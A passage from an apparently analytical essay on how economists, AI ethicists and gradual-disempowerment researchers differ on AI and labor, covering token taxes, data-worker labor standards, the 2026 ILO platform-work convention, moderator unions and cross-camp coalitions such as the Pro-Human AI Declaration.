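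The paper discusses poor countries but never mentions data workers. Collecting the tax where customers live would bring those countries some revenue. If Kenyans spent $50 million a year on AI services, a 10 percent tax would give their government $5 million. But Kenya would get nothing when an American used a chatbot that Kenyans had helped to train. Casar's bill wouldn't help data workers either, judging by the uses its sponsors describe, although one sponsor argued that workers deserve a share when AI "profits off human work". Ethicists would therefore predict no change in labelers' pay under either tax, and nothing in the other two accounts suggests otherwise.

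### Labor standards along the data supply chain

Data workers would gain more from rules about data work itself. If a labeler earns 2 dollars an hour at a firm that could pay up to 6, a minimum wage of 4 dollars would double her pay, and the firm would still have reason to keep her. But if the client could get the work done in another country for 3 dollars, or by an AI for a few cents, she would lose the job.

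Ethicists tend to expect the first result and economists tend to worry about the second, but their disagreement is about the facts of each case. Both would accept that the minimum helps her as long as the client's best alternative would cost more. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that better standards do nothing to keep society dependent on human work in the long run.

Evidence from factories favors the ethicists. Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse studied campaigns in the 1990s that pressured companies such as Nike over sweatshop conditions at their Indonesian suppliers. Wages rose substantially at the factories concerned. Some smaller plants closed, but the researchers found no significant effect on employment.

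In Bangladesh, Laura Boudreau ran an experiment with 29 international clothing companies and 84 of their suppliers. When the companies enforced a local law on worker safety committees, the suppliers complied more often and safety improved slightly, with no sign of lower wages or fewer jobs. But the companies couldn't replace the suppliers' workers with software, so the results apply better to moderators who know a rare language than to people who draw boxes around cars in images.

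Data workers may soon have a treaty to rely on. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted a convention on platform work on June 12, 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first to set binding global standards for gig work, including on pay, safety and management by algorithm. The convention covers data work as well as driving and delivery, according to Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026).

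But countries still have to ratify the convention and change their own laws, as Garcia (2026) points out in *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy*. It also concerns digital platforms, so it may not protect people who moderate content in an outsourcing firm's office, as most of the moderators who sued Meta did. A country that hopes to attract data work also has some reason not to ratify it.

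A union can negotiate with clients in many countries without waiting for those countries' governments to act. UNI Global Union's *Content moderators launch first-ever global alliance* (2025) reports that moderators from nine countries founded a global alliance in Nairobi in April 2025. That June, the alliance asked Meta, Alphabet, TikTok and OpenAI to protect moderators' mental health throughout their supply chains. In a survey of 206 moderators for UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, 81 percent said their employer needed to do more to protect moderators' mental health.

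A client that accepts such rules for all of its contractors can no longer avoid them by moving the work from Nairobi to Manila, but it could still replace the moderators with AI. If these agreements spread and clients respond mainly by automating, that would support the economists' account, whereas the same number of people doing the work on better terms would support the ethicists' account.

### Steering AI toward helping workers

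Daron Acemoglu and other economists want governments and firms to favor AI that makes workers more useful over AI that replaces them. Governments could start with taxes. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labor at about 25 to 34 percent but equipment and software at about 5 percent. Bill Gates has complained that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", as Osmonbekov reports.

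An experiment in customer service shows why the groups could judge the same tool differently. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 agents who got an AI assistant that suggested replies. On average, the agents solved about 15 percent more problems an hour. The newest and least skilled agents improved by about 30 percent, while the best hardly improved at all.

An economist would say this helped workers, at least the novices. But the veterans became easier to replace, since a novice with the assistant could now do much of what they did. The assistant had also learned from past conversations, especially those of the best agents. An ethicist would ask whether the company had paid those agents for making their own skills less scarce, and whether it also used the software to monitor everyone. Kulveit and colleagues would mainly ask how long the company would still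 need the agents.

Steering can't protect people's leverage if AI eventually does better alone than with a human partner. In chess, teams of people and computers beat computers alone for some years, until the computers improved so much that the people had little to add. If the same happened in business, a company that kept its human partners would lose to one that didn't, unless the law required both to keep them.

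The blogger jesswhittles suggests a law of this kind in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*. It proposes looking for jobs that society shouldn't automate because they let humanity keep important kinds of power, for instance in politics, the economy or infrastructure. An economist who wanted to steer AI would choose jobs in which a tool could make people much more productive, and an ethicist would probably start with the workers who had suffered most, so neither would necessarily choose the people who run a power grid.

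jesswhittles admits that this makes less sense for anyone concerned about individuals who lose their jobs, since there is no obvious reason why some of them should matter more than others. A protected grid operator would have a good deal of leverage. A displaced translator would benefit only if the operator was willing to use that leverage on the translator's behalf.

The essay connects two of the groups by considering displacement at its most extreme, and jesswhittles calls the assumptions behind this debatable but not unreasonable. A commenter rejected the assumption that AI will do most cognitive work, arguing that people keep finding new uses for their minds, such as reading and programming. Economists make the same argument when they expect new human tasks to appear.

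jesswhittles also sees a possible alliance between people who worry about humanity as a whole and people who work with groups that are already marginalized, such as disabled or mentally ill people. Both need to know what kinds of power people need for a good life and how to get them without a job. That could bring in many ethicists. But data workers have jobs and little power, and the essay doesn't discuss them.

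### Coalitions and their reasons

Members of these groups have begun to work together. Researchers who study gradual disempowerment have held workshops on what might follow AGI. At the December 2025 workshop, Korinek lectured on the economics but admitted he had little to say about alignment.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has supporters among economists, AI ethicists and alignment researchers. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor signed it. So did David Krueger and Deger Turan, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with four others, and Meredith Whittaker, who cofounded the AI Now Institute to study AI's effects on society. Other signatories include the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, and some conservatives and religious groups.

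The signers' reasons differ. In *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, Hardin (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, on the threat to jobs and the concentration of power in the hands of "a handful of billionaires and their machines", whereas Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies talks about families, American workers and a "transhumanist project" to supplant them.

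The declaration's 33 principles are broad enough for both. One states that AI's economic benefits "should be shared broadly", without mentioning wages, payments or shares in companies. Another requires democratic support for decisions about how AI transforms work. None mentions the people who label data or moderate content, though one gives everyone rights over their personal data.

In spring 2026, 40 organizations sent Congress a letter about protecting workers. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) lists unions, the research institute Data & Society and the AI safety group Encode among the signers. The Future of Life Institute joined after the letter was sent. The letter covers risks to workers' privacy, rights and income stability, as well as discrimination, and describes these risks as "not new". It attributes them to "persistent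 power imbalances in the labor market", much as Bivens and Zipperer do. It doesn't mention the Future of Life Institute's main worry, superhuman AI that nobody can control, which would be a new risk.

The institute's October 2025 statement against superintelligence does the opposite, listing many reasons for a single demand. The Decoder reports that it warns of economic upheaval, loss of human control, threats to civil liberties and possible extinction, so someone who worried about only one of these could sign it.

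### Whether a shared policy needs a shared theory

People who disagree about causes still have good reasons to cooperate. Tawil compares people who expect AI to destroy many jobs within about a decade, people who expect slow change, and people who expect more new jobs than lost ones. He recommends policies that make sense for all three groups, including better data and wage insurance. Someone who lost a 60,000-dollar job and took one at 40,000 might get half of the difference from wage insurance, or 10,000 dollars a year. The program works whether millions of people need it or only a few thousand.

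This works because those three camps disagree mainly about speed and the number of new jobs. Wage insurance does less to bring economists, ethicists and disempowerment researchers together. Someone who can't find any job has no new wage to insure, and an American program wouldn't cover a moderator in Nairobi. Better data would help all of them more, but only if governments agreed to measure contracts and bargaining power as well as jobs.

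In 1847, a coalition with little common theory won British factory workers a law that limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day. Some of the votes in Parliament came from landowners who were angry with the mill owners for winning free trade in grain. They and the workers needed to agree only on the number of hours. Mill owners soon got around the law by staggering shifts. In 1850 the movement's leader in Parliament, Lord Ashley, accepted a compromise that closed the loophole but allowed ten and a half hours on most days. The coalition split over this concession, and many of the workers felt betrayed.

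An AI coalition could split in a similar way over how to spend the money from a token tax, since a dollar spent on one goal isn't available for another. Economists might want to spend it on displaced Americans, ethicists might want part of it for the workers who trained the models, and disempowerment researchers might prefer to buy assets that a later government would find hard to take away. The Project Liberty Institute added a supportive statement to its signature on the declaration, but even there it noted that some provisions "will need elaboration" before they become policy.

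Some potential partners disagree about whether AI can do what the others fear. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips describes this split on the political left. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna regard talk of existential risk as a scam that makes the technology seem more powerful than it is. Other critics think such talk distracts from data workers' conditions. Phillips replies that the dangers are real, and wants unions and state regulation to confront them together. People who think AI is mostly hype could still support better contracts for moderators, but they would have little reason to support a tax meant for a world without jobs. They might also see the tax campaign as free advertising for AI companies if it relied on those companies' predictions.

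Unions also have conflicting interests. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that many have found reasons to back the AI industry. Electricians and pipefitters build data centers, for example, so some of them would lose work if AI development paused. Labelers in Nairobi could also lose their jobs, since companies that train fewer models need fewer labels. An ethicist who wanted better terms for those labelers and a safety researcher who wanted the pause could sign the same declaration, and then have to argue about whether to compensate the people the pause put out of work.
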